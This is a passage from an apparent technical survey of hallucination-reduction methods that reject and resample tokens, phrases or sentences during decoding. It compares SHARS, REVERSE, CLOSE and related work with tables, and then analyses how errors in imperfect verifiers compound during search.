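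StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require general knowledge, was the only test without a passage. On it, Token-Guard raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 62.3% to 69.4%. Zhu and colleagues compare this with DoLa, which went from 60.1% to 64.1% in its own paper, but the two experiments were not identical, since their starting accuracies differ. The result suggests that Token-Guard can do more than copy from a passage, but it does not show that the method can catch a wrong name or date, because yes/no answers contain neither.

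## Is it better to resample a token, a phrase or a whole sentence?

The methods covered so far reject text in pieces of very different sizes. KCTS searches token by token, Monitoring Decoding rebuilds blocks of three tokens, and HaluSearch compares whole sentences. Replacing a token takes little computation, but the token may not yet state anything that could be true or false. A sentence usually does, but rejecting it discards more text, including any true statements in it. The amount of text the verifier judges can also differ from the amount the program deletes, and several recent methods set the two separately.

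### What each size costs

Claims are easier to judge than sentences. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models from the Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4 families write biographies and short texts on subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. They split each answer into sentences and into single claims, then graded both against Wikipedia. For every combination of model and question set, the best claim detector beat the best sentence detector, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80 for claims and 0.57 to 0.72 for sentences.

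Many sentences mix true and false claims. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were right, but only 46% of the sentences were. (The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the sentences included opinions, which the claim test left out.) A program that rejected every faulty sentence would discard more than half of this model's sentences, and many true claims with them.

A rough calculation shows that resampling single phrases can discard far fewer tokens than resampling whole sentences. Suppose a 24-token sentence has six phrases of four tokens each, every phrase has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the verifier makes no mistakes. All six phrases are right in 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of attempts, so resampling whole sentences discards about 21 tokens for each sentence kept, while resampling single phrases discards fewer than 3.

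Resampling a phrase works only if the phrase has a true ending that the model can find. Suppose a biography has reached "She was born in" and the model hasn't learned the birthplace. Resampling the phrase will produce one town after another. If the program goes back to the start of the sentence, the model can write about something it has learned.

A program could also judge a piece of text by its effect on the final answer. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in mathematics in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* They had a model finish the same partial solution many times and counted how often it reached the right answer. Over the course of one solution by Qwen3-14B, the success rate fell from 89% to 19%, yet no single step caused a statistically clear drop. The average change was about 5 percentage points per step, and detecting a change that small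 would take roughly 1,600 completions from before the step and as many from after it. The effect of a typical token would be even harder to measure.

Xiong and colleagues then trained a small adapter on the model to reject bad steps. For training, they counted a step as bad if it was the first at which the success rate had clearly fallen a set fraction below its starting level. For three models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, resampling the rejected steps raised average accuracy on five sets of contest problems by 5.4 to 10.1 points and used 21% to 40% more tokens. Rejecting steps at random made no difference to one model's accuracy, lowered another's, and raised the third's by only 3.6 points, compared with 10.1 using the adapter. Most steps needed no replacement. Of 27 candidates sampled from one point, only two left the model with a 50% chance of success or less.

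A biography has no final answer to check, so a verifier has to judge its claims directly.

### SHARS: judge claims, reject sentences

SHARS (Segment-wise Hallucination Rejection Sampling) does this for long factual answers. Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, designed it to work with any detector, and their own version uses semantic entropy. It tries its alternatives one after another and never compares several branches side by side. A summary of the paper on the website Papernotes describes these steps:

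1. The base model writes a sentence.
2. The detector splits the sentence into claims and pairs each claim with the person or thing it is about.
3. For each claim, the detector writes several questions that the claim should answer, samples several answers to each, and computes their semantic entropy. It flags the claim if the average is above a threshold.
4. If every claim passes, the program keeps the sentence. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from those claims. If none pass, the program rejects the sentence.
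5. The model continues from the text the program has kept. After a set number of rejections in a row, the program ends the answer.

The last step lets the program decline a question at the start, or stop partway through an answer once the model has written the part it seems able to get right.

#### Adapting the detector to long text

Semantic entropy treats disagreement between sampled answers as a sign of error, which fails if a question has several right answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. A detector might turn this claim into the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, a writer and a presenter, so the sampled answers could all differ and all be right. A narrower question, such as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", reveals the answer. In their tests, the best detectors that used questions about single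 claims had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.65.

SHARS makes three changes to deal with this. It keeps the name of the person or thing attached to each claim, so that a question can't refer to the wrong one. It prompts for questions with an unambiguous answer. It instructs the model to give every valid answer, so that one sample should list all of Ryan's professions instead of picking one. According to Papernotes, these changes raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73 on a set of biographies with Qwen3-32B. A much simpler method, asking the model how likely its statement was to be true, reached 0.70, so the improvement over it is small. The detector still misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

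Bouchard and colleagues got better results by sampling ten other answers to the original prompt and testing whether they supported each claim. On biographies, this method had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79, though with different models. It could suit correction during decoding because the other answers depend only on the prompt, so a program could sample them once and check every new claim against them. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no benefit from sampling more than five. However, a true claim would look unsupported if none of the sampled answers mentioned its subject, which could happen often in a system that moves to a new subject when a claim is rejected.

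A trained classifier would need even less compute. Han, Band and colleagues report in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that probes on a model's hidden states do about as well on long text as methods that need many samples. Since SHARS accepts any detector, such a probe could replace the repeated questioning.

#### Moving on after a rejection

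If the program deleted a rejected sentence and sampled again from the same point, the model might produce much the same sentence. SHARS instead temporarily keeps the rejected sentence in the context and has the model continue from it. The model usually moves on to a new point, and the program leaves the rejected sentence out of the entropy calculation. However, the next sentence could build on the false one. The table uses figures from Papernotes to compare this method with resampling by temperature alone.

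| After a rejection | Mixed sentences | Questions answered | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the next sentence | rewritten | 91.8% | 69.4% |
| Resample by temperature | rewritten | 95.6% | 64.8% |
| Write the next sentence | discarded | 54.4% | 73.5% |
| Resample by temperature | discarded | 40.1% | 76.2% |

Factual precision is the share of facts in the answers that the evidence supports. Moving on gave higher precision when the program rewrote mixed sentences, so building on the rejected sentence can't have been a serious problem there. Whether the program rewrote mixed sentences mattered more than how it resampled. Without rewriting, precision rose, but the program answered only about half of the questions and took 60% longer because it had to throw away so many partly true sentences.

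Rewriting from a list of accepted claims also worked better than giving the model the original sentence and telling it to delete the false parts, at least in small and medium-sized models.

#### Does the answer lose correct information?

A system can raise precision by writing less, so the number of true facts matters too. The next table gives results for Qwen3-32B on FactScore, a benchmark that checks each fact in generated biographies against Wikipedia. Self-Endorse, which checks answers for self-consistency, was the strongest rival method.

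| Method | Questions answered | Unsupported facts | Supported facts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 8.8 | 9.7 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 4.9 | 8.4 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, informative setting | 92.9% | 4.2 | 11.7 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, precise setting | 82.4% | 3.1 | 11.1 | 78.4% |

SHARS halved the number of unsupported facts and increased the number of supported ones. The model keeps writing after a rejection, so new facts can replace the false ones. But if the counts cover only the questions that each method answered, the stricter setting would average 0.824 × 11.1 = 9.1 supported facts over all questions, slightly fewer than the 9.7 for greedy decoding. The informative setting would still be ahead, at 10.9.

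Declining difficult questions also raises precision without improving any answer, but this explains only part of the gain. Even if the greedy answers to the extra questions that SHARS declined had contained no true facts, leaving them out would have raised greedy decoding's average precision to only about 56% for the informative setting and 63% for the precise one, well below SHARS's 73.5% and 78.4%.

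Deleting doubtful claims from a finished answer loses more information than resampling. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims, accuracy on biographies rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, the filter kept only about 45 of the 72 true ones, discarding more than a third of the correct information. The models and detectors differ from those in the SHARS experiment, but the comparison still favors resampling.

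The detector seems to have mattered less than the loop around it, as SHARS still reached 70.1% precision when token entropy replaced semantic entropy. SHARS also uses 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding, according to Papernotes, and much of that goes to questioning every claim.

### Going back to the phrase: REVERSE

Researchers have tested shorter rollbacks most thoroughly on vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. These models often describe objects that aren't in the picture. These mistakes are easy to study because just naming an object amounts to claiming it is there, and people have labelled the objects in large collections of photographs.

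REVERSE, the method in *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to mark its own doubtful phrases. It adds three markers to the vocabulary. The first opens a phrase that describes the image, the second closes a phrase the image supports, and the third closes a phrase the image doesn't support. The researchers made 1.3 million training samples from existing answers, creating false versions of many of them. Each false answer stops as soon as the third marker appears. The training objective skips the words inside a false phrase, so the model learns to recognise the phrase without learning to write it.

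When the model finishes a phrase, the program checks the probability of the marker that labels the phrase doubtful. That probability is usually tiny even for a false phrase, so the program doesn't wait for the marker to appear. With LLaVA models, it backtracks if the probability exceeds 0.003. It first returns to the end of the last phrase the model marked as supported. After ten failed attempts there, it goes back to the last punctuation mark, on the assumption that the error began earlier. After 50 attempts in all, it stops and returns the text with a warning.

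REVERSE raises the temperature slightly with each new attempt, up to a limit. It doesn't forbid the rejected words, because that would often rule out harmless ones such as "a" or "the" and make the text clumsy. It can also list the phrases that may be wrong as a hint in the prompt.

The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 36.4% of its captions. Training alone left this rate at 36.3%, while adding resampling lowered it to 30.5%. The hint hardly changed the rate but recovered a little detail. So the model's ability to mark its errors helped mainly because the program resampled in response.

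The program went back to resample at least once in 63% of captions. Only about 36% of captions contained a hallucination before resampling, so at least four in ten of the captions it interrupted had no error by the benchmark's count. Wu and colleagues report that none of these interruptions turned a correct object into a false one, so the unnecessary ones mostly added time.

### Going back to the word: Verifier-Guided Decoding

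Verifier-Guided Decoding deletes even less. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the base model unchanged and check each object as soon as its name is complete. Their verifier is a linear classifier that measures the attention from the object's name to the image and to the first token of the text, in each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Trained on about 4,000 labelled mentions, it had an AUROC of 0.935 with LLaVA-1.5, compared with about 0.70 for the model's confidence in its words.

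A model's KV cache stores some of its calculations for each token it has processed, so the model doesn't have to repeat them for every new token. A token's entries depend only on the text up to that token. If the program cuts the cache just before a flagged word, the model returns to the exact state it was in before it wrote the word, without recalculating anything.

After the text is cut, a model using greedy decoding would write the same word again, so the program bans that word and its synonyms before the model continues. On 4,500 images with short captions, the program intervened in 15% of captions and took 1.61 times as long as greedy decoding.

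At its standard setting, which aims to keep 90% of correctly named objects, the method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucination from 36.4% to 19.1% on the AMBER benchmark. Coverage, the share of the objects in an image that the caption mentions, barely changed, from 51.0% to 50.8%. With Qwen2-VL-7B, coverage fell much further, from 68.4% to 55.6%, although the target was the same.

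The rollback helps only if the verifier is good. When Yang and colleagues used the model's confidence as the only signal, the share of object mentions that were false rose from 7.8% to 8.5%. Deleting even one word needlessly can replace a real object with an absent one.

### CLOSE and the price of being strict

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) mostly uses the model itself as the verifier. Wang and Lai found that vision-language models often answer "no" when asked whether an object they have just described is in the image. When an object first appears in a caption, the program asks the model this question in a separate branch. It gives the model the image but not the caption, because including the caption made the answers slightly worse. The model answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects it had hallucinated.

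The program combines the model's answer with a score from a classifier trained on the model's hidden states without human labels. It then rejects a fixed share of mentions, starting with the riskiest. The table shows the results as Wang and Lai raised that share, using LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on 500 photographs.

| Share of mentions refused | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects mentioned | Real objects lost |
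|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 431 | 0 of 1,232 |
| 20% | 29.2% | 183 | 50 (4.1%) |
| 30% | 16.2% | 92 | 144 (11.7%) |
| 40% | 6.6% | 35 | 276 (22.4%) |
| 50% | 3.6% | 19 | 412 (33.4%) |

Refusing 30% of mentions lowered the share of faulty captions by 68%, and refusing 50% lowered it by 93%. But higher refusal rates also remove far more real objects for each absent one. The first step removes about five absent objects for every real one, and going from 20% to 30% removes about one for every real one. The last step, from 40% to 50%, removes 136 real objects and 16 absent ones. A user who can't tolerate any errors might accept that, but for most purposes the lower refusal rates look better.

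The other methods follow the same pattern. This table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method at a mild and a strict setting. The image samples differ slightly between papers, so small differences in the percentages mean little.

| Method and setting | Captions with an absent object | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| REVERSE, mild | 37.0 | 52.2 |
| REVERSE, strict | 13.6 | 26.9 |
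| Verifier-Guided Decoding, mild | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding, strict | 13.4 | 38.2 |
| CLOSE, 20% refused | 29.2 | 50.3 |
| CLOSE, 50% refused | 3.6 | 35.5 |

The two methods that delete single words or short phrases first, and ban what they reject, kept more detail than REVERSE at their strict settings. But they also use different verifiers, so we can't tell from the table how much rollback size contributed.

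#### One word or more

Wang and Lai tested how far to roll back. CLOSE normally goes back further as it catches more errors in the same sentence. After the first error, it deletes only the object's name. After the second, third and fourth errors, it returns to the start of the noun phrase and also bans the phrase's first token. After the fifth, it either ends the sentence before the rejected object or deletes the whole sentence.

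Rolling back only one word each time, with the same verifier, left more hallucinations in all four combinations of model and image set. The number rose from 9 to 40 for LLaVA-1.5 on 100 photographs, but by only 1 to 4 in the other three combinations. The shorter rollback kept 9 to 21 more real objects in three of the four combinations. So deleting one word preserves more of the caption, but sometimes it leaves a phrase that still needs an object, and the model adds another wrong one.

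When a word is banned, the model may write a similar one instead. After the program rejected "bowl" in a description of a refrigerator, the model wrote "bowel", and after it rejected "microwave", the model wrote "microwaving". CLOSE uses a table of related words and misspellings to catch these variants. Without the table, the number of captions in which a rejected object reappeared rose from 0–3 to 4–26, depending on the model and the images.

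Other errors shifted to objects the verifier did not check. The standard version checks only objects on the benchmark's official list. In a test with Qwen3-VL-8B, it removed every hallucinated object on that list, but hallucinated objects outside the list rose from 153 to 210, an increase that a benchmark counting only listed objects would have missed. A version with a much larger vocabulary cut the total from 312 to 9 but also lost 24% of the real objects.

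### What carries over to text without an image

The mechanics of rollback work equally well for text. Any model that keeps a KV cache can return to an earlier word with little extra computation, and a program can start with a short rollback and go further back if the first attempts fail. Text differs in what the verifier can judge and in what the model can write instead.

The word "handbag" in a caption is already a claim, but a name in factual prose means little without the sentence around it. "Sydney" is wrong after "the capital of Australia is" but right after "the largest city in Australia is". A verifier for text can therefore check a claim only once it is complete, often at the end of a clause. The program could still delete only the wrong name if the verifier can locate the error within the claim. SHARS avoids having to locate the error by rewriting the sentence from the claims it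 accepts.

This also makes bans riskier. If an object isn't in a photograph, a program can safely ban its name for the rest of the caption. But banning "Sydney" for the rest of an article about Australia would prevent many true statements. A text system should lift the ban after the sentence, or ban only the false claim, which is harder to express as a list of words. A false date could also be reworded as "the late 1980s", and no dictionary of synonyms would catch every variant.

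Asking the model again is also less informative for text than for images. When CLOSE queries the model about an object, the model can check the image again, which doesn't depend on what it has written. A text-only model asked about a birthplace can only draw on the same memory that produced the error. Retrieved documents are the closest equivalent to the image, and Varshney and colleagues' verifier caught far more errors when it used them than when it relied on the model's memory. If a program queries the model without documents, it should probably leave the answer written so far out of the prompt, as CLOSE does with the caption.

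The right size of rollback also depends on what the user asked for. A caption can leave out a doubtful handbag and mention a chair instead. A biography can also swap one detail for another, so going back to the start of a sentence lets the model write about something it knows better. SHARS produced more true facts this way. But if the user asks only for a person's birthplace, the model can't choose a different fact. Resampling the town's name can help if the right town is among the model's candidates. If it isn't, a longer rollback only lets the model phrase a guess differently, and the program should look up the answer or decline the question.

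## What happens when the verifier is wrong?

All of these searches rely on a verifier's scores, and verifiers for factual text make many mistakes. The detector in SHARS, for example, ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one only 73% of the time. A large scoring error can lead the search to choose a false statement, and small errors that may hardly matter for any single token can add up over hundreds of tokens.

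### The value of a partial text

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, begin with what a perfect verifier would report about an unfinished text. Their answer is its value, the average quality of the finished text if the base model writes the rest:

V(y_1 … y_t) = E[R(y_1 … y_T) | y_1 … y_t]

Here T is the length of the finished text and R is its quality, for example 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise. If the base model completes "The capital of Australia is" truthfully 40% of the time, that opening has a value of 0.4. Adding "Canberra" raises the value to nearly 1, and adding "Sydney" lowers it to nearly 0. HaluSearch estimates something like this value with its rollouts, and KCTS trains a classifier to predict it.

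The goal is to produce each finished text y with a probability proportional to P(y) · R(y), the base model's probability times the text's quality. KCTS has the same target. With exact values, a program could do this without a search by weighting each candidate token by its probability times the value of the text it leads to, then sampling from those weights. But exact values usually take far too much computation, so verifiers learn approximate ones from samples.

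### How a small bias adds up

In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes the letters "a", "b" and "c" with equal probability, and a text is good if it contains no "c". A correct sampler would write "a" and "b" equally often. Suppose the verifier's only mistake is to rate every text ending in "a" 10% too high. The sampler then writes "a" with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524. In a text of 400 letters, "a" appears about 209.5 times on average instead of 200. Chance alone gives this count a standard deviation of 10, so the shift is roughly one standard deviation.

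For a bias of ε, the shift in standard deviations is

√T · ε / (2 + ε)

so it grows with the square root of the length. At 10,000 letters, the same 10% bias produces a shift of 4.8 standard deviations, and the biased texts hardly overlap with the correct ones. The verifier is never more than 10% wrong about any text, but the sampler applies the error again at every a. A text with 220 a's becomes 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to one with 200. A greedy program that always took the best-rated letter would write nothing but a's.

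All the texts in this example are good because none contains a c, so the bias only changes which good texts appear. In prose, a verifier that scores cautious or familiar phrasing slightly higher could make a long answer drift towards that style without adding any false claims.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't compound if the ratings are consistent, meaning that each text's rating equals the average rating of its possible one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The ratings in the three-letter example fail this condition, and a classifier trained directly on finished texts isn't guaranteed to meet it.

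### A verifier that reacts one step late

In the second example, the texts consist of 0s and 1s, and texts with more 1s are better. A correct sampler would write a 1 about 73% of the time. The verifier's values are exact but arrive one step late, so it rates each text as if the last digit were missing. Both candidates for the next digit then get the same rating, and the sampler writes a 1 only half the time.

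Delays like this are common in factual text, where a verifier often can't rate a claim until the clause ends. The late rating still shows whether the previous digit was a good choice, but a program can use that information only if it can delete tokens.

### A random walk that can step back

VGB, the method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, treats writing as a random walk on the tree of possible texts. At every step it can add a token or delete the last one. The weight for adding a token is the base model's probability for it times the rating of the longer text. The weight for deleting is the rating of the current text. The program draws its next move according to these weights. (In the version they analyse, it also stays where it is half the time, which simplifies the proofs.)

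This lets the walk use the late ratings. After writing a 1, it deletes it on the next move 41% of the time, and after writing a 0, 65% of the time. In the three-letter example, it deletes an a 51.2% of the time and a b 48.8% of the time, which offsets its tendency to write too many a's.

The weights also make the walk move from a text to its one-token extension as often as it moves back, in the long run. A finished text has only one neighbour, the text one token shorter, so the time the walk spends at a finished text depends only on its probability under the base model and its rating. If the final ratings are exact, errors in the earlier ratings don't change how often each finished text appears relative to the others.

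Those errors do slow the walk down. Even with exact ratings, the walk is as likely to go back as forward, because a text's value is the average of the values of its extensions. Reaching the end of a text of T tokens therefore takes on the order of T² steps, or 160,000 for 400 tokens. The proof's bound on the number of steps also grows with the fourth power of 1 + ε, the factor by which ratings may be off, so a factor of two raises the bound sixteenfold.

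The strong guarantee needs an exact check of the finished text, and no such check exists for a biography. For cases without one, Rohatgi and colleagues prove only that most of the texts an ideal sampler would produce still have a reasonable chance of appearing. If the final check rates a falsehood as true, the walk will return to that falsehood as readily as to a fact.

#### What the experiments measured

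None of the experiments with VGB tested factual accuracy. The most detailed one used a small language model trained to write balanced brackets. The researchers gave the model a type of opening that was rare in its training data, trained a verifier on 10,000 of its completions, and sampled 3,000 completions with each method. Each step adds or deletes one token or, in the best-of methods, generates one candidate token.

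| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token sampling with the verifier | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each token | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

With the same verifier, the ability to step back raised accuracy from 58% to 93%. Taking the best of eight candidates for each token was even more accurate and needed about a third as many steps, but it kept producing the same few completions. Rohatgi and colleagues care about variety because they want to preserve the base model's range, though variety matters less to someone who wants a single correct birthplace. The version with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, came close to the best of eight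 on accuracy and used fewer steps. However, in a related test it lost VGB's advantage in matching the correct distribution of texts.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than token-by-token sampling did, and the two methods were about equal on the other measures. VGB also produced more valid test cases when the verifier used an average of the hidden states of the tokens written so far, but not when it used only the last token's hidden state. Many hallucination probes use a single token's hidden state, so they may need retraining before they can guide a method like VGB.

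### How accurate does the verifier have to be?

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how well tree search works with verifiers of different accuracy. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries, as well as short programs to solve school mathematics problems. They compared tree search with re-ranking, which generates several complete programs and keeps the one rated best. To simulate a verifier of a chosen accuracy, they computed each program's score from the correct answer and then inverted some of the scores at random.

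When the verifier was 80% accurate or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking. Its results rose sharply at 90%, where it began to do better than re-ranking. This is probably because tree search rates each step by the best score among its trial completions. If a wrong opening has five completions, all wrong, and the verifier inverts 20% of scores, the chance that at least one completion gets a top score is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. If the verifier inverts 10%, the chance is still 41%. Tree search makes a choice like this at every step, rather than once as re-ranking does.

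They then tested real verifiers, including a version of CodeLlama-13B fine-tuned to recognise correct queries. The table shows results on two sets of database questions, Spider and the harder Bird. Verifier accuracy is the share of pairs in which the verifier scored the correct query higher than the wrong one. The other columns show the percentage of questions answered correctly. Greedy decoding answered 62.3% of questions correctly on Spider and 16.0% on Bird.

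| Verifier | Spider: verifier accuracy | Re-ranking | Tree search | Bird: verifier accuracy | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama | 69.7 | 61.5 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| The same, after running the query | 88.5 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 85.1 | 23.7 | 21.7 |
| Perfect (simulated) | 100 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 100 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

With the weakest verifier, tree search and re-ranking both did worse than using no verifier. Running the query gave the verifier outside evidence, and both methods then beat greedy decoding, but re-ranking still did better than tree search. Tree search did better only with the perfect verifier, and its lead on Bird was small enough to be due to chance.

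Chen and colleagues' accuracy measure is close to AUROC, so it can be roughly compared with the scores of hallucination detectors. The strongest probes that Obeso and colleagues trained reached about 0.90 on long answers, and most other detectors score well below that. Yet SHARS raised factual precision by 21 points with a much weaker detector, so the 90% threshold can't be a minimum for every kind of correction. Chen and colleagues' threshold comes from queries, which are right or wrong as a whole, whereas the biographies SHARS corrects improve with each false claim removed. SHARS also resamples until the text passes, instead of picking the highest-scoring output from a large tree. And Chen and colleagues compared tree search with re-ranking by the same verifier, which is harder to beat than greedy decoding. Their threshold applies best to deep searches that select whichever output scores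 highest.

### Choosing at random instead of taking the best

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, from November 2026, describes a method (VGSC) that tries to keep the verifier's guidance without always following its highest score. The base model proposes one reasoning step at a time. One verifier estimates the probability V that the step is correct, and a second estimates the probability Q that the solution will end in the right answer. The program accepts the step with probability

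(V · Q)^α

where α sets how much it trusts the verifiers. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it draws one of them at random, favouring those with better ratings. It writes five solutions this way and takes a vote on the final answer.

The exponent α has a large effect on acceptance. A step with V = 0.9 and Q = 0.8 has an acceptance probability of 0.72 at α = 1 but only 0.04 at α = 10. For a better step, with V = 0.95 and Q = 0.9, the probability falls from 0.86 to 0.21. At α = 10, the better step is therefore more than five times as likely to be accepted, but the program rejects most proposals. It used the fallback draw at about 46% of steps with α = 1 and at up to 71% with α = 20. The proof that accepted steps follow the ideal distribution therefore often doesn't apply, although the paper calls use of the fallback relatively infrequent.

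The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the base model and 7-billion-parameter verifiers trained on mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of the five sets of reasoning questions, and the average across all five.

| Method | Average | MATH | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 47.9 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 |
| 25 answers, vote weighted by verifier | 59.4 | 80.5 | 67.0 | 49.8 |
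| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0 | 77.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| Beam search on future outcome, then vote | 60.7 | 79.0 | 66.6 | 49.5 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 54.5 |

Beam search guided by a verifier's step-correctness scores gained almost 7 points over a single sample on MATH, which covers the subject the verifier was trained on, but the same search and verifier lost 11 points on ScienceQA. A verifier for factual text will often face subjects missing from its training data, so search could also make factual text less accurate.

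VGSC beat the best beam search by 2.4 points on average but used about a third more computation. It also performed comparatively well when the researchers added random noise to the verifiers' scores, especially on ScienceQA. They didn't test verifiers that consistently prefer one kind of wrong answer, an error that is harder to average out than random noise. Unlike VGB, VGSC can't return to a step it has already accepted.

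### Errors the verifier shares with the base model

No search method can correct an error that the verifier makes consistently. In the Australian example, the base model proposes Sydney 50% of the time and Canberra 40% of the time. Suppose the program resamples until the verifier accepts a city, and the verifier accepts Canberra 90% of the time and any other city 20% of the time. The share of answers naming Canberra then rises from 40% to 75%. If the verifier shares the base model's mistake and also accepts Sydney 90% of the time, Canberra's share rises to only 43%. Drawing more candidates would not help, because the verifier would still accept Sydney as readily as Canberra.

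The risk is greatest when a model judges its own work. CodeLlama-13B ranked its own correct programs above its wrong ones in only 58% of pairs on Spider, 49% on Bird and 62% on the mathematics problems. GPT-4-Turbo, judging the same programs, did so in 77%, 76% and 94%. CodeLlama may simply have been a weak judge, so these results don't prove that it made the same errors in judging programs as in writing them. In half of a sample of its judging mistakes on Bird, it preferred a query that would not run.

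When Chen and colleagues ran the programs and gave CodeLlama the results, its accuracy rose to 84% on Spider and 80% on Bird, but only to 71% on the mathematics problems. A program can run without an error and still calculate the wrong thing. For factual text, checking that a date has a valid format would be a similarly weak test. Checking the date against a retrieved document would be much stronger, unless the document contains the same mistake. A second model from another family may also help.

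### Text that the verifier overrates

A longer search also has more chances to turn up a wrong answer that the verifier overrates. Suppose each wrong answer independently has a 5% chance of scoring above the right one. With one wrong answer among the candidates, the search picks it 5% of the time. With ten, the chance that at least one outscores the right answer is 40%, and with fifty, 92%. This risk applies to HaluSearch because it runs many rollouts, although averaging their ratings gives some protection against a single rating that is too high by chance.

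Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case in a method that revises a program repeatedly and keeps the version its verifier rates highest. When they told CodeLlama-13B to fix its mathematics programs, it copied each program and added explanations in English. The results no longer ran, but CodeLlama, which was also the verifier, rated them higher, probably because the explanations shared words with the problem. Accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for greedy decoding. Rejecting programs that didn't run raised it to 42.2%. A factual verifier that rewards similarity to the prompt, as Token-Guard's does, could fail in the same way.

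The problem also occurred with the best verifier tested. On Spider, re-ranking correctly answered 37 questions that repeated revision did not. In 15 of them, revision had found the correct query but then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. Tree search made a similar mistake earlier in the process. Once it had overrated a wrong partial query, it rarely explored anything else.

When the verifier is wrong, more computation can lower accuracy. In the VGSC experiments, beam search guided by step correctness began to do worse on ScienceQA once the program kept three or more solutions and tried as many candidates for each step. It remained competitive on MATH, where the problems were like those the verifier was trained on. Wei and colleagues describe the same pattern in their survey and recommend re-ranking, or a vote among a few answers, when the verifier's scores are only weakly related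 to correctness. They report that search usually helps only slightly with open-ended writing when there is no way to check correctness.

A verifier can also look accurate in testing and fail during a search. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which every good text has an opening that the base model almost never writes. On ordinary samples of 40 tokens, the verifier's average error is about one in a million, but after the rare opening, its ratings contain no information about how to continue. A search that follows the verifier into unusual text is likely to reach text unlike any the verifier was tested on. A fairer test would measure the verifier's accuracy on text that the search itself has produced.

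Even with a perfect verifier, a search can discard the opening that leads to the best text, because an opening's value is its average reward over possible completions. In another of their examples, with 20-digit texts, one opening guarantees a reward of 1/512. The other earns a reward of 1, but only with a specific ending that the base model writes once in 1,024 attempts. The second opening has the lower value, so beam search discards it unless the program keeps more than 512 branches. Sampling in proportion to probability times reward would earn the full reward about a third of the time.

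### False alarms and vague answers

If the verifier flags a true claim, the search wastes time when it restores the claim, and the answer may lose a detail when it doesn't. This favors vague statements, because a verifier is less likely to flag "in the early twentieth century" than "in 1932". When errors are rare, most flags can be false, so the search may favor vague wording at many points in an answer.

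Suppose the base model fills a gap with a correct date 56% of the time, a wrong date 24% of the time and a vague but true phrase 20% of the time. The verifier rejects 80% of the wrong dates and always accepts the vague phrase, and the program resamples until something passes. These rates are invented. The table shows what the program ends up writing.

| False-alarm rate | Correct date | Wrong date | Vague phrase | True statements |
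|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 56% | 24% | 20% | 76% |
| 10% | 67% | 6% | 27% | 94% |
| 30% | 61% | 8% | 31% | 93% |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% lowers the share of correct dates by 6 points but overall truthfulness by only about 1 point, so a benchmark that counts only errors would barely show the damage. Similarly, in reasoning, VGSC reports that a verifier of single steps can favour a step that restates the problem, since it is correct but makes no progress. VGSC's second score, for the final outcome, helps to correct this. A factual system would need a similar reward for answering the question.

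*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information image descriptions lose when a model uses methods to reduce hallucination. It tests six methods on three vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. All six adjust the model's probabilities, attention or hidden states as it writes, without a separate verifier or tree search. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 photographs. Recall is the share of the objects in a photograph that the caption mentions.

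| Method | Captions with an absent object | Share of mentioned objects that are absent | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.6% | 14.8% | 79.6% |
| VCD | 53.8% | 16.0% | 80.0% |
| M3ID | 56.2% | 15.7% | 82.2% |
| AGLA | 55.2% | 14.7% | 78.2% |
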